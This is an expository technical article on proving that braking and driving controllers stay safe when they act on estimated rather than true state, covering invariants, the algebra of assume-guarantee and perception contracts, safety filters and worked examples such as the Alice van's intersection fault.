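# Proving a Controller Safe When It Acts on Estimated State: Assume-Guarantee Contracts from Sensor to Brake

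## Controllers, estimators and safety proofs

A controller is the part of an automated machine that decides what the machine does next, such as when to brake or how far to steer. It works from estimates of the positions and speeds of the things around it. Other software computes these estimates from sensor readings, and they are usually a little wrong. Collisions depend on where objects actually are, so a safety proof has to be about the actual values, even though the controller never has them. One way to get such a proof is to prove something separate about each part of the machine and then combine the results, which computer scientists call assume-guarantee reasoning.

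Automatic emergency braking is a good running example because it is simple and already common. The system monitors the road ahead and applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough or at all. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the road-safety institute IIHS, reports that twenty manufacturers now fit it to nearly every vehicle of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. Making it work well is harder. US regulators want systems that intervene at up to 90 mph for a moving vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

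### The closed loop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 50 metres ahead. This speed and gap are the true state, meaning the actual values of the quantities that matter for safety. The car's camera and radar deliver only pixels and echoes. The estimator, which may be a classical filter, a neural network or a chain of both, turns this data into a state estimate, say a speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 52 metres. The estimation error is then two metres in the gap. The controller uses the estimate to decide whether to brake.

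The controller's decision affects how the car moves, and the sensors take their next readings from the result. Control engineers call the car and its surroundings, including the road and the lorry, the plant. The estimator, controller and plant form a closed loop because each one's output affects the next one's input, with the plant's output feeding back to the estimator through the sensors. An error in the estimate can therefore affect later readings. If the controller waits until the estimated gap falls to 40 metres and the estimate is two metres too long, braking starts when the real gap is 38 metres, and every later camera image comes from a car that is closer to the lorry than it should be.

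Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, describe the loop as a game of alternating turns. The environment moves first, changing its state under the last command it received. The control software then reads the new situation and issues another command. They count the car's own hardware as part of the environment. The software can only request braking, and how much it gets depends on the tyres and the tarmac.

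### Safety properties and invariants

The standard vocabulary comes from work on computer programs. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For a car, "the gap never reaches zero" is a safety property and "the car eventually arrives" is a liveness property. A parked car can satisfy the first without satisfying the second, so a safety proof is no evidence that a machine is useful. The safety property for a braking system is a condition on the true state, requiring the real gap to stay above zero at every moment of every trip.

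Nobody can check every moment of a trip of unlimited length one at a time. The way round this is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here is a toy car, nine metres from a wall, in two lines:

```
start:   gap = 9
repeat:  if gap > 2 then gap := gap - 2
```

At each step, the car moves forward two metres if the gap ahead is more than two metres, and otherwise stays still. Two checks prove that the gap always stays above zero. First, the gap starts at 9 metres, which is above zero. Second, if the gap is above zero before a step, it is still above zero afterwards. If it is more than 2 metres, subtracting 2 leaves a gap above zero, and if it is 2 metres or less, the car does not move. The gap therefore stays above zero after any number of steps.

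If the test changes from "gap > 2" to "gap > 1", the car is still safe, because the gap runs 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and stays at 1. But the proof fails. Its second check has to work for every gap above zero, and a gap of 1.5 passes the new test and becomes minus 0.5. The car never reaches a gap of 1.5, but the condition "the gap is above zero" is too weak to rule it out. We can fix the proof by using a stronger condition, that the gap is an odd whole number and at least 1. This holds for the starting gap of 9. An odd number above 1 is at least 3, so subtracting 2 leaves an odd number that is at least 1. The stronger condition also implies that the gap is above zero.

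Most real proofs use an invariant. The rule for loops that Platzer (2019) sets out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* has three premises: the invariant holds initially, one pass through the loop preserves it, and it implies the safety property. Platzer's example is a ball dropped from height H, with the claim that its height x stays between 0 and H. This claim is not itself an invariant, because a ball at height H that is moving upwards satisfies it but a moment later does not. The invariant that works relates height to speed v, with 2gx = 2gH − v² and x ≥ 0, where g is gravity. Since v² is never negative, x can never exceed H. Similarly, a useful invariant for a braking car has to relate the gap to the speed, because no brake can keep a one-metre gap above zero at 20 metres per second.

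### Proof and testing

Formal verification means proving, usually with software that checks each step, that every behaviour a mathematical model allows satisfies a stated property. Platzer's models combine program instructions with differential equations for motion. They can leave open whether the car in front speeds up or brakes, and the proof must then hold in either case. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for these models, has helped to verify obstacle avoidance for ground robots and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

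A test runs the actual system from one starting point under one set of conditions. Passing is evidence about nearby conditions, but deciding how far that evidence applies takes judgement. More testing does not fix this, because the number of cases grows too fast. Jones (2023) notes in *Three Early Formal Approaches to the Verification of Concurrent Programs* that two programs of only 15 steps each, running side by side, can interleave their steps in more than 150 million ways. A car also adds speeds, gaps and road conditions that vary continuously.

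Unlike a test, a proof does not involve the real car. Platzer remarks that renaming the file containing the bouncing-ball model to "car" and proving it again makes no actual car safer. The model is inaccurate even for real balls, because the proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Monitors that compare the model with a real ball's motion would report a violation.

One partial solution, suggested by Astorga and colleagues, is to let the modelled car skid by any amount up to some limit instead of modelling exactly how wet the road is. A proof for that model also holds for every real road whose behaviour the model can reproduce. Whether a given road stays within the limit still has to be measured, because it can't be proved.

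### Why one proof of the whole loop is out of reach

A few equations describe a braking car well enough, and the controller may be a page of code, but the estimator is hard to verify, at least when it is a neural network fitted to example images. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels. With 256 levels for each of three colours, there are 256^(1000×600×3) possible pictures, a number with more than four million digits.

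The bouncing-ball proof can cover infinitely many heights because the equations of motion are simple enough to reason about symbolically. Neural networks are not, at least at scale. Verifying even simple ones is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried it on networks built for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 internal units. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known correct answers, they proved 177 regions of the input space safe. In 125 of these the network could give no wrong advice, and in the other 52 they could exclude only particular wrong answers. The method therefore established safety only in separate regions of a five-input space, and the camera picture has 1.8 million inputs.

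A second obstacle is that nobody can write down what to prove, and faster computers would not change this. We would like a theorem such as "whenever a lorry is 50 metres ahead, the estimated gap is between 48 and 52". Stating it mathematically requires defining the set of all images that a camera could record of a lorry at 50 metres, including in rain, against a low sun, or with a tarpaulin flapping off the back, and no such definition exists. Astorga and colleagues conclude for this reason that the correctness of the perception part "cannot be formally proven", and they turn to extensive testing instead.

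Researchers have proved a substitute property called local robustness, which requires that small changes to an image leave the output the same or nearly the same. This is useful because tiny perturbations can fool these networks, but it doesn't ensure that the output is accurate. A network that reports 80 metres for an image of a lorry 50 metres away, and for every slightly altered copy, is still locally robust.

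A proof about the whole loop is also hard to maintain, because it covers only one particular network. Retraining that network on new images changes the function it computes, so the proof no longer holds, including the parts about the brakes and tyres, which have not changed.

### Splitting the proof

All three difficulties are in the estimator, which is a reason to treat it separately in the proof. The simplest assume-guarantee rule, as Păsăreanu and colleagues give it, has two premises. If one component satisfies a property P whenever an assumption A holds, and the rest of the system satisfies A, then the whole system satisfies P. For the brake, P is "the true gap stays above zero" and A might be "the estimated gap is always within two metres of the true gap". Engineers then prove that the controller and the car keep the gap above zero for any estimate within those two metres. That proof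 involves no images, because a single number with a bounded error replaces the 1.8 million inputs.

A contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. Astorga and colleagues developed a version for estimators, called a perception contract, that is tied to the errors a particular system can tolerate. The estimator's part of the contract still needs evidence, which for a camera will mostly come from testing. The combined result is therefore a theorem whose premise is tested rather than proved. That is weaker than an end-to-end proof but much better than testing the whole car, because the tests now have a precise target. An error above two metres counts as a failure even when nothing was in the way.

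Contracts also reduce the verification needed after retraining. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that updating a component need not require verifying the complete system again, provided the new version meets the same contracts and interface obligations. If the retrained network passes the estimator's checks, the braking proof still holds.

The two-premise rule assumes that the estimator meets its guarantee unconditionally, which it often does not. For example, a camera may be accurate only below some speed, and the controller sets the car's speed, so each part relies on the other. Rules exist for such circular cases, but to be sound they need an additional argument, typically by induction over time.

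### Where the method came from

Assume-guarantee reasoning began with concurrent programs that interfere with each other. By the end of the 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare had shown how to prove properties of a program running alone, using a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. This approach breaks down when programs share memory, because another program may change a value that the first has just stored before the first reads it again. Susan Owicki's 1975 method was to prove each program correct as if it ran alone, then check that no step of one program invalidated the proof of another. If that check failed, the developer had to start over.

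In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), Cliff Jones added two conditions to each program's specification. A rely-condition states what the developer may assume about interference from outside, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference that the program itself may cause. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, had specified each process by a pair of assertions for processes that interact only by exchanging messages, which is closer to how an estimator passes numbers to a controller. Pnueli (1985), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, took up modular reasoning in temporal logic, a formal language for claims containing words like "always" and "eventually".

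*Assume-guarantee reasoning for hierarchical hybrid systems* (Henzinger, Minea and Prabhu, 2001) later applied the method to hybrid systems, which combine the discrete steps of a computer with the continuous motion of a physical machine. Carmakers had their own reason to want this method, because they buy components from many suppliers and need to specify what each part must do before they can put the parts together. By 2018, the theory had grown to fill a monograph of more than 270 pages, *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste et al., 2018).

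Păsăreanu and colleagues added learned perception to the scheme that same year, using an emergency-braking system as their illustration. The car had to stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. One contract required the brakes and vehicle to stop the car in time if the network's label was "red". The other required the network to give every image close enough to a known example the same label as that example. The logic is sound, but the second contract doesn't cover images unlike any known example, and a car on the road will meet many of these. Later work has tried to bound perception errors more directly. One such attempt replaced the vision system with a simpler approximation. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises it for relying on measured precision to link the approximation to the real perception errors, with no formal bound on how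 often those errors would fall outside the approximation.

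## Why a proof about the true state fails for the estimate

A bound on the perception error helps only if the controller's safety proof includes that error as a variable, and the usual proof doesn't. Let x be the true state and x̂ the estimate, so that the estimation error is e = x̂ − x. A controller is a function k from states to actions. The usual proof assumes the action is u = k(x) and shows that it keeps x inside a safe set under every disturbance the model allows. In a real car the action is u = k(x̂), which is k(x + e). The proof covers this action only when the error doesn't change it, so that k(x + e) = k(x).

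The toy car from the previous section shows where the argument breaks. It moved two metres whenever the gap was above 2, and the proof had to check that such a step leaves the gap above zero. If the car tests its estimated gap instead, the check changes:

```
gap > 0 and gap > 2      implies  gap - 2 > 0    true
gap > 0 and gap + e > 2  implies  gap - 2 > 0    false: gap = 1, e = 1.5
```

An error of 1.5 metres makes a one-metre gap look like 2.5 metres, so the controller doesn't brake and the car drives into the wall. Raising the braking threshold from 2 metres to 3.5 repairs the proof if the theorem also assumes that the error never exceeds 1.5 metres, because an estimate above 3.5 then implies a real gap above 2.

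*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) models the sensor, estimator and controller together. The sensor turns the true state x into an observation p(x), the estimator q turns this observation and an error e into an estimate x̂, and the controller π acts on x̂. The true state then moves according to f(x, π(q(p(x), e)), d), where f is the plant's law of motion and d is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A proof that ignores estimation uses f(x, π(x), d) instead, which assumes that the controller acts on the true state.

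If the controller is already fixed, a proof can treat e as one more disturbance, like the wind, as Lin and colleagues do. This fails when the proof also has to find the safe action, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a standard method for computing the states from which a machine can stay safe. That method picks the best action separately for each true state. Suppose a tyre is lying in the road, half a metre left or right of the lane's centre, too close for the car to stop. The car can avoid a tyre on the left by steering right and one on the right by steering left, so each true state has a safe action. But if both states can produce the same estimate, the controller has no single action that is safe in both.

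### Three claims, and the van that lost its place in the queue

Three claims about a car on the road are easy to confuse:

- The estimate is safe, meaning that x̂ satisfies the safety property.
- The true state is safe, meaning that x satisfies it.
- The controller obeyed its rule, meaning that the action was k(x̂).

An engineer can check the controller's rule by inspecting the code and check the estimate by reading the car's log, but neither check establishes that the true state is safe. If the log records only estimates, it may show no safety violation even when the car has hit something.

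*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) describes an example of this problem. The scenario is loosely based on tests of Alice, a modified Ford van, before Caltech entered it in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles. Alice approaches an intersection where several cars are already waiting, detects them and brakes to give way. Braking pitches the van forward, so its lidars (laser range sensors) point at the ground and no longer detect the waiting cars. When Alice stops, the lidars tilt back up and detect the cars again. The planner now classifies them as new arrivals that must wait for Alice, and the van drives into the occupied intersection.

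In the modeled scenario, Alice is fourth in the queue, behind three waiting cars. If all three leave, the planner's rules move Alice to first place and keep it there until it takes its turn. These rules give the right answer as long as a car that disappears from the data has really driven away.

Graebener (2024), in *Formal Methods for Test and Evaluation*, shows the failure with a car at an intersection. The true occupancy was 1 (other cars present), but the perceived occupancy was 0. The planner's "my turn" signal and the speed were both 1. The planner satisfied its rule that turn plus perceived occupancy must not exceed 1, and the tracker, which sets the speed, satisfied its rule that speed must equal turn. The safety score is 1 minus occupancy minus speed, and it must not be negative. It is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 with the perceived occupancy but 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 with the true occupancy, which means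 the car drives into an occupied intersection.

The estimate was safe and the planner and tracker followed their rules, but the true state was unsafe. The fault lies with perception, because its contract in the later model guaranteed correct detection unless visibility was poor, and visibility was good. Graebener and colleagues point out that such a result can mean either that the component failed or that its contract described the operating conditions badly. Here the contract seems to be the problem. The lidars were working, but they were pointing at the tarmac because the van was braking, and the contract has no assumption about braking. Adding one would make the guarantee accurate, but perception's guarantee would then depend on the planner's commands.

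Alice's developers knew that their decision logic had a gap of this general kind. *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving in an Urban Environment* (Du Toit, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, 2008) lists as a shortcoming that the logic did not explicitly account for uncertainty. The developers had meant to add this but ran out of time. The paper covers driving along roads and omits the intersection logic, so it is only indirect evidence about the queue.

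A different fault put Alice out of the competition. Burdick, duToit and colleagues report in *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge* that the van completed two of the three qualification tests but failed to qualify because of the tests of merging into traffic. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013), in *Verifying Cyber-Physical Interactions in Safety-Critical Systems*, trace the failure to a limit on how fast the steering could turn at low speed. Alice could not follow a sharp left turn and drifted off its path, which made an obstacle-avoidance routine brake. The planner then produced an even sharper turn, and the cycle repeated in the middle of a busy intersection. The fault had not appeared in more than 300 miles of test driving. Better estimates would not have helped, because the problem lay in how the control software interacted with the steering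 hardware.

### Why a verified safety filter can still fail

Engineers often prove nothing about the everyday controller, which may be a neural network. Instead, they add a safety filter, a small verified module that overrides the controller only when the state reaches the edge of an unsafe set. This set includes collisions and every state from which the worst disturbance can force a collision whatever the car does, such as a gap shorter than the stopping distance.

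Paudel and Borquez (2026) explain in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* why running such a filter on an estimate is unsound. One reason is that the true state may already be in the unsafe set when the filter engages. Suppose the car needs 25 metres to stop and the filter brakes when the estimated gap falls to 25. If the estimate is two metres too long, braking starts at a real gap of 23 metres and the car hits the lorry, even though the filter behaved as verified.

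A margin added to the braking threshold may cover the estimation error at one moment but not later, because the error changes as the estimator reacts to new measurements and disturbances. With three extra metres, the filter brakes at an estimated gap of 28 metres, which is a real gap of 26 if the error is still two metres. If glare raises the error to five metres during the approach, the real gap is only 23 when the filter brakes, and the car is again too late. The error can also jump after the filter has started braking. The estimated gap then rises back above the threshold, and the filter returns control to the everyday controller during the emergency stop.

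A margin big enough for the worst glare would solve both problems, but the car would then brake early on clear days too. Paudel and Borquez object to fixed margins for this reason. In their simulations, filters that treated the estimate as the true state caused collisions, and filters that tracked the estimator's changing uncertainty nearly eliminated them. The uncertainty-tracking filters were also less cautious than equally safe filters with added padding.

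### What an engineer can promise about the error

How well a proof can handle estimation error depends on what someone can guarantee about that error. The easiest guarantee to use is a fixed bound, such as that the estimated gap is always within two metres of the real one. Lin and colleagues argue that assuming a bounded error loses no generality, since one can always choose a bound large enough to cover every error that will occur in use. That is true, but a bound that large may leave the machine unable to do anything. If the camera sometimes misses a lorry completely, the bound has to be as long as the camera's range, and a car that allows for that much error can never move off.

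A bound that depends on the state is often more realistic. If the error is at most 5 per cent of the gap, it is at most 2.5 metres at a gap of 50 metres and half a metre at 10. In one of Paudel and Borquez's simulations, a car locates itself from a beacon, and the measurement noise grows with its distance from the beacon. This pattern suits braking because the estimate improves as the gap shrinks. But the size of the bound depends on the true gap, which the controller doesn't have.

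Delay produces an error even when the sensor is perfect. At 20 metres per second, a measurement that is a tenth of a second old puts a stationary lorry two metres further away than it is. At 40 metres per second, the error is four metres. When a car is closing on an obstacle, delay always makes the obstacle seem further away, which is the dangerous direction, so the error does not average out. Limits on the delay and the closing speed together bound the error in metres.

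Missed and invented objects need a different sort of promise, because they leave no distance error to bound. If the system has not detected the lorry, it has no estimate of the gap. A usable promise would be that every vehicle within 60 metres appears in the estimate within three camera frames. An invented object makes the car brake unnecessarily. This can't bring the gap ahead to zero, so it doesn't violate the safety property used so far, but it can endanger the car behind.

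Random error can often be described only by how likely each size of error is, because it has no maximum. Suppose the error in the measured gap follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one metre. About one reading in 740 is then more than three metres too long. At ten readings a second, that happens every 74 seconds on average. A wider margin makes such errors rarer, but with a true bell curve no margin excludes them, so the proof can only support a probabilistic conclusion.

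### From truth to estimate, and from estimate to truth

An error bound determines both which estimates can occur at a given true state and which true states are possible given an estimate. The difference is easy to overlook when the bound is fixed, because the two ranges look identical. With a bound of two metres either way, a real gap of 40 metres can produce estimates from 38 to 42, and an estimate of 40 can come from real gaps of 38 to 42.

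A sensor that never reads short but can read up to 25 per cent too long will give an estimate between 40 and 50 metres when the real gap is 40 metres. If the estimate is 40 metres, the real gap could be anywhere from 32 to 40 metres, because 32 × 1.25 = 40. An engineer who mistakenly used the range from 40 to 50 for the real gap would conclude that the lorry is at least 40 metres away, when it may be at 32.

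Testing measures the range of estimates at a known true state. Engineers park a lorry at a surveyed distance, record what the estimator reports, and repeat. The controller has only the estimate, so it needs the range of true states that could have produced it. Converting the first range into the second is simple for a bound on a single number, as above. It is harder when the detector can miss an object, because the true states behind a report of "no car" include an empty road and every occupied road on which the detector can fail.

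Earlier estimates can narrow this range. If three cars were waiting at an intersection a second ago and are missing from the current estimate, they may have left, or the lidars may have stopped detecting them. The second possibility is a reason to wait, but Alice's planner considered only the first, that the cars had left.

When errors are random, the conversion must also account for how common each true state is. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of the frames that contain one. If one frame in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, about one in 100,000 of the frames reported as empty actually contains one. On a street where half of all frames contain a pedestrian, that figure rises to about one in 100.

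### The separation principle and its limits

Treating the estimate as the truth is exactly right in one well-known case, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. In LQG, the plant is linear, meaning that the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the state and the action, plus noise. The sensor readings are also linear in the state, all the noise is Gaussian, and the aim is to minimise the average of a quadratic cost, such as the squared deviation from a target gap plus the squared effort.

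The best controller for this problem has two parts. A Kalman filter combines the readings into the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. The controller then applies u = −Kx̂, where K is the same matrix that would be best if the true state were known. This is the separation principle: one team can design the estimator and another the controller, and the combination is optimal. The equations show why:

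```
rate of change of x = (A - BK)x - BKe + w
rate of change of e = (A - LC)e + Ln - w
```

Here A describes how the plant moves by itself, B the effect of the action, C what the sensors measure and L how strongly the filter corrects its estimate. The disturbance is w and the sensor noise is n. The error e appears in the equation for x, so a bad estimate disturbs the car, but neither x nor the action appears in the equation for e. The controller therefore cannot make the estimate better or worse, so uncertainty about the state is no reason to change the action.

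None of this guarantees that the gap stays above zero. Bell-curve noise has no largest value, so in this model every controller has some chance of a collision. Average squared deviation is also the wrong measure of safety. Suppose one cruise control is always one metre off its target gap of 50 metres, which gives an average of 1. Another is exactly on target except at one moment in 10,000, when it is 50 metres too close and hits the car in front. Its average is 2,500 / 10,000 = 0.25, so it scores four times better than the first.

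Changing the filter only partly helps. Paudel and Borquez contrast the Kalman filter with the H-infinity filter, which minimises the worst-case error under unknown disturbances instead of the expected error under assumed noise. That is closer to what a safety proof needs, but a controller that ignores the remaining error can still brake too late.

The equations also stop separating when the plant or the sensors are nonlinear. The extended Kalman filter uses a linear approximation of the system around the current estimate, so its uncertainty depends on where the machine goes. For example, a car that drives away from its beacon gets worse measurements. In Alice's case, the command to stop tilted the lidars towards the ground, so the action affected the estimation error. A controller designed as if its estimate were exact could not allow for that effect.

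## Assume-guarantee contracts and how they combine

When a proof treats the estimation error as a variable, one team has to bound it and another has to rely on that bound. A contract records this arrangement as a pair (A, G), where the component must satisfy the guarantee G only when the assumption A holds. For an estimator, A might be "there is no fog" and G "the estimated gap is within one metre of the real gap".

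*The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) traces the algebra of these pairs to C. Negulescu, who called them process spaces and used them for concurrent programs. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a general model for system design in which a component can have several contracts for different kinds of requirement. The formulas below follow *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023), which takes several of them from the monograph by Benveniste et al.

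### What it means to satisfy a contract

A behaviour is a complete record of every variable in the model, such as the fog, the real gap and the estimated gap over a whole trip. A property is a set of behaviours, and the theory treats a component as the set of all behaviours it permits. Two components working together permit only the behaviours that both permit, so joining them means intersecting their sets. In the formulas, ∩ means "and", ∪ means "or", ¬ means "not", and P ⊆ Q means that every behaviour in P is also in Q.

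An environment E is admissible for the contract (A, G) if E ⊆ A. A component M satisfies the contract if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every admissible E. The largest admissible environment is A itself, so it is enough to check that M ∩ A ⊆ G, or equivalently M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A. An estimator whose contract assumes no fog can therefore output anything in fog without violating the contract.

Different pairs can therefore represent the same contract. If an estimator assumes no fog, guaranteeing "error at most 1" is equivalent to guaranteeing "error at most 1, or fog". The usual convention is to replace G with the largest equivalent guarantee, G ∪ ¬A, which puts the contract in canonical, or saturated, form. All the formulas below use this form.

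### Refinement and conjunction

A contract C = (A, G) refines C′ = (A′, G′), written C ≤ C′, when A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′. C assumes less and guarantees more, so any component that satisfies C can replace one built for C′.

Suppose the design needs an error of at most one metre when there is no fog. A supplier offers an all-weather estimator with an error of at most one metre in clear air and five in fog. This estimator is good enough, but it would fail a comparison of the guarantees as written, because five metres is more than one. Saturation fixes this by changing the required guarantee to "error at most one metre, or fog", which includes everything the supplier's estimator can do.

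Conjunction combines two contracts for the same component:

C ∧ C′ = (A ∪ A′, G ∩ G′)

Suppose one contract bounds a camera's error at one metre by day and another bounds it at three metres by night. Their conjunction requires the camera to work in both conditions and to meet the bound for each. Merging two contracts, by contrast, produces a contract that provides both guarantees only when both assumptions hold. For example, if accuracy depends on a clean lens and speed depends on a cool processor, the merged contract guarantees accuracy and speed only when the lens is clean and the processor is cool.

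Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used the proof assistant Coq to check that set formulas like these match the abstract definitions behind them. The paper also illustrates the value of machine checking, because its printed definition of conjunction swaps ∪ and ∩, while the Coq version is correct.

### Composition, worked for a brake

Composition gives the contract for two components joined together:

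C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂. The combined assumption comes from a principle that Incer and colleagues credit to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport: an admissible environment for the whole, joined with either component, must be admissible for the other component. The first component could be anything inside G₁, so an environment E must satisfy E ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂, or equivalently E ⊆ A₂ ∪ ¬G₁. By the same argument, E ⊆ A₁ ∪ ¬G₂. Intersecting the two right-hand sides and multiplying out gives the formula, because in saturated form ¬G₁ lies inside A₁ and ¬G₂ inside A₂. In effect, the environment has to satisfy only the parts of each assumption that the other component doesn't guarantee.

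For the brake, x is the real gap, so e = x̂ − x is the error in the estimated gap. The estimator assumes no fog and guarantees |e| ≤ 1. The controller assumes |e| ≤ 2 and guarantees x > 0. (This second contract covers the car as well as the software.) The formula gives:

```
saturated guarantees
   G1:  fog, or |e| <= 1
   G2:  |e| > 2, or x > 0

assumption of the whole: at least one of
   A1 and A2:  no fog and |e| <= 2
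   not G1:     no fog and |e| > 1
   not G2:     |e| <= 2 and x <= 0
```

The first two cases of the assumption cover every possible error, so together they reduce to "no fog". The third case describes a car that crashed despite receiving a good estimate, which cannot happen if the controller and car satisfy their contract.

This result is correct but awkward, because it still mentions the error, which is internal to the car. To remove the estimate x̂, and the error with it, we may strengthen the assumption and weaken the guarantee, since the exact composition refines any contract obtained that way. The new assumption has to be sufficient whatever the estimate is. "No fog" is sufficient, while the third case fails as soon as the error exceeds 2. For the guarantee, no fog implies |e| ≤ 1, which implies |e| ≤ 2, which implies x > 0. The resulting contract is:

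(no fog, x > 0)

### Why the estimator's contract mentions the true state

The estimator's guarantee limits x̂ − x, so the real gap x has to be one of its variables, even though no component can read it. This is legitimate because engineers reason about the contract, and the component doesn't have to evaluate it. A contract about x̂ alone could require only something like "the estimate is between 0 and 100 metres", which a program that always outputs 50 would satisfy. Eliminating x̂ during composition would then remove the estimator's whole guarantee and leave no link to the real gap.

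In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) define a contract's assumption as a set of input signals and its guarantee as a set of pairs, each with an input signal and an output signal. The requirement on the output can therefore depend on the input, which they call natural for sensors. They treat the actual motion of the vehicle ahead as the input to a car's perception system.

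### Quotient: the contract for a missing part

Engineers often have a controller and a target for the whole car but no estimator yet. The quotient is the weakest contract that the missing part can have:

C / C′ = (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

Here C is the target contract and C′ is the contract of the existing part. The missing part may assume that the target's assumption holds and that the existing part meets its guarantee. It must then ensure that the target's guarantee and the existing part's assumption both hold.

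With the target (no fog, x > 0) and the controller's contract from above, the guarantee simplifies to "fog, or |e| ≤ 2". We can loosen the assumption to "no fog", which makes the contract slightly stricter but means it no longer mentions the gap. The estimator's error must therefore be at most 2 metres when there is no fog. The estimator in the worked example guarantees at most 1 metre, so a less accurate one would be enough.

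### Linear inequalities: Pacti

Real contracts have many conditions, and every operation makes the formulas longer. The open-source Python package Pacti carries out the operations and eliminates internal variables automatically. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) begins with contracts made of linear inequalities. Each component has a list of inputs and outputs. Its assumptions may involve only inputs, and its guarantees may involve both.

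One Pacti example has two buffers in series. The first assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees that its output o is at most i. The second assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees that its output o′ is at most o. Pacti uses the first guarantee to turn the condition on o into a condition on i, and returns the contract (i ≤ 1, o′ ≤ i). The pair therefore has a stricter input limit than the first buffer alone. In the brake example, by contrast, the estimator's guarantee implied the controller's assumption, so composition added no new condition.

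They also use the quotient to derive requirements for an object detector in a car approaching a crosswalk. The car must behave safely towards a pedestrian at distance d with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), for d from 1 to 10. The existing controller achieves a probability of at least 1.58t − 0.622, where t is the fraction of pedestrians the detector recognises, provided t is at least 0.6. Requiring this bound to meet the target gives t ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, which is the requirement Pacti computes, so the detector must recognise about 96 per cent of pedestrians at distance 1. These numbers only illustrate the method, since the target probability falls to zero at distance 10. A recognition rate is also an average over test images, which is much weaker than a bound on every error, and combining such guarantees takes more than ordinary inequalities.

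Linear inequalities can't express a stopping distance exactly, because it grows with the square of speed. Feedback is a bigger obstacle for a brake, because Pacti rejects two components that feed each other if either one's assumption restricts an input from the other. The brake's closed loop has this structure, since the controller assumes that the estimate is good. Using the error as the connecting variable avoids the problem here. The estimator then maps weather to an error, and the controller and car map that error to a gap. This stops working if the estimator's accuracy depends on the gap or the speed, because the assumptions are then circular.

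### Linear programming for moving vehicles

Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2021), in *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming*, use inequalities that relate each time step to the next. They test whether a perception contract feeding a driving contract refines a contract for the whole car. This requires three implications:

1. The whole car's assumption implies the perception system's assumption.
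2. The whole car's assumption and the perception guarantee imply the driving system's assumption.
3. Adding the driving guarantee to these implies the whole car's guarantee.

The test solves one linear program for each inequality that needs proving, so it scales well. Each program finds the largest possible violation of its inequality, and refinement holds exactly when none of these maximums is above zero. The test requires that any two consecutive values allowed by the conditions can be continued into an infinite allowed signal.

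In the example, a car must stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead. The perception contract relates the leader's measured position to its true position, allowing for noise of up to δ and a delay of up to 0.1 seconds. The driving contract requires the follower to stay the two-second distance plus δ behind the leader's measured position. The leader's true position is never more than δ behind the measured one, so the follower is also at least the two-second distance behind the true position. All three maximums were exactly zero, so the proof holds with no margin. The follower also kept its distance in 100 simulated runs, but this adds little evidence because the simulation used only delays and noise within the contract's limits.

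The delay is harmless in this model because an old measurement puts the leader further back than it is, so the gap looks too short. This depends on the follower knowing its own current position exactly. If a car measures only the distance to the vehicle ahead, an old measurement makes the gap look too long when the car is closing in. The model also avoids feedback, because the follower's movements don't affect how well it measures the leader. Sharf and colleagues leave feedback loops to future work.

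### Temporal properties: GR(1)

A car can stay safe by never moving, so ruling that out takes a liveness property as well as a safety property. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic. GR(1) formulas combine conditions that hold at the start, always, and infinitely often.

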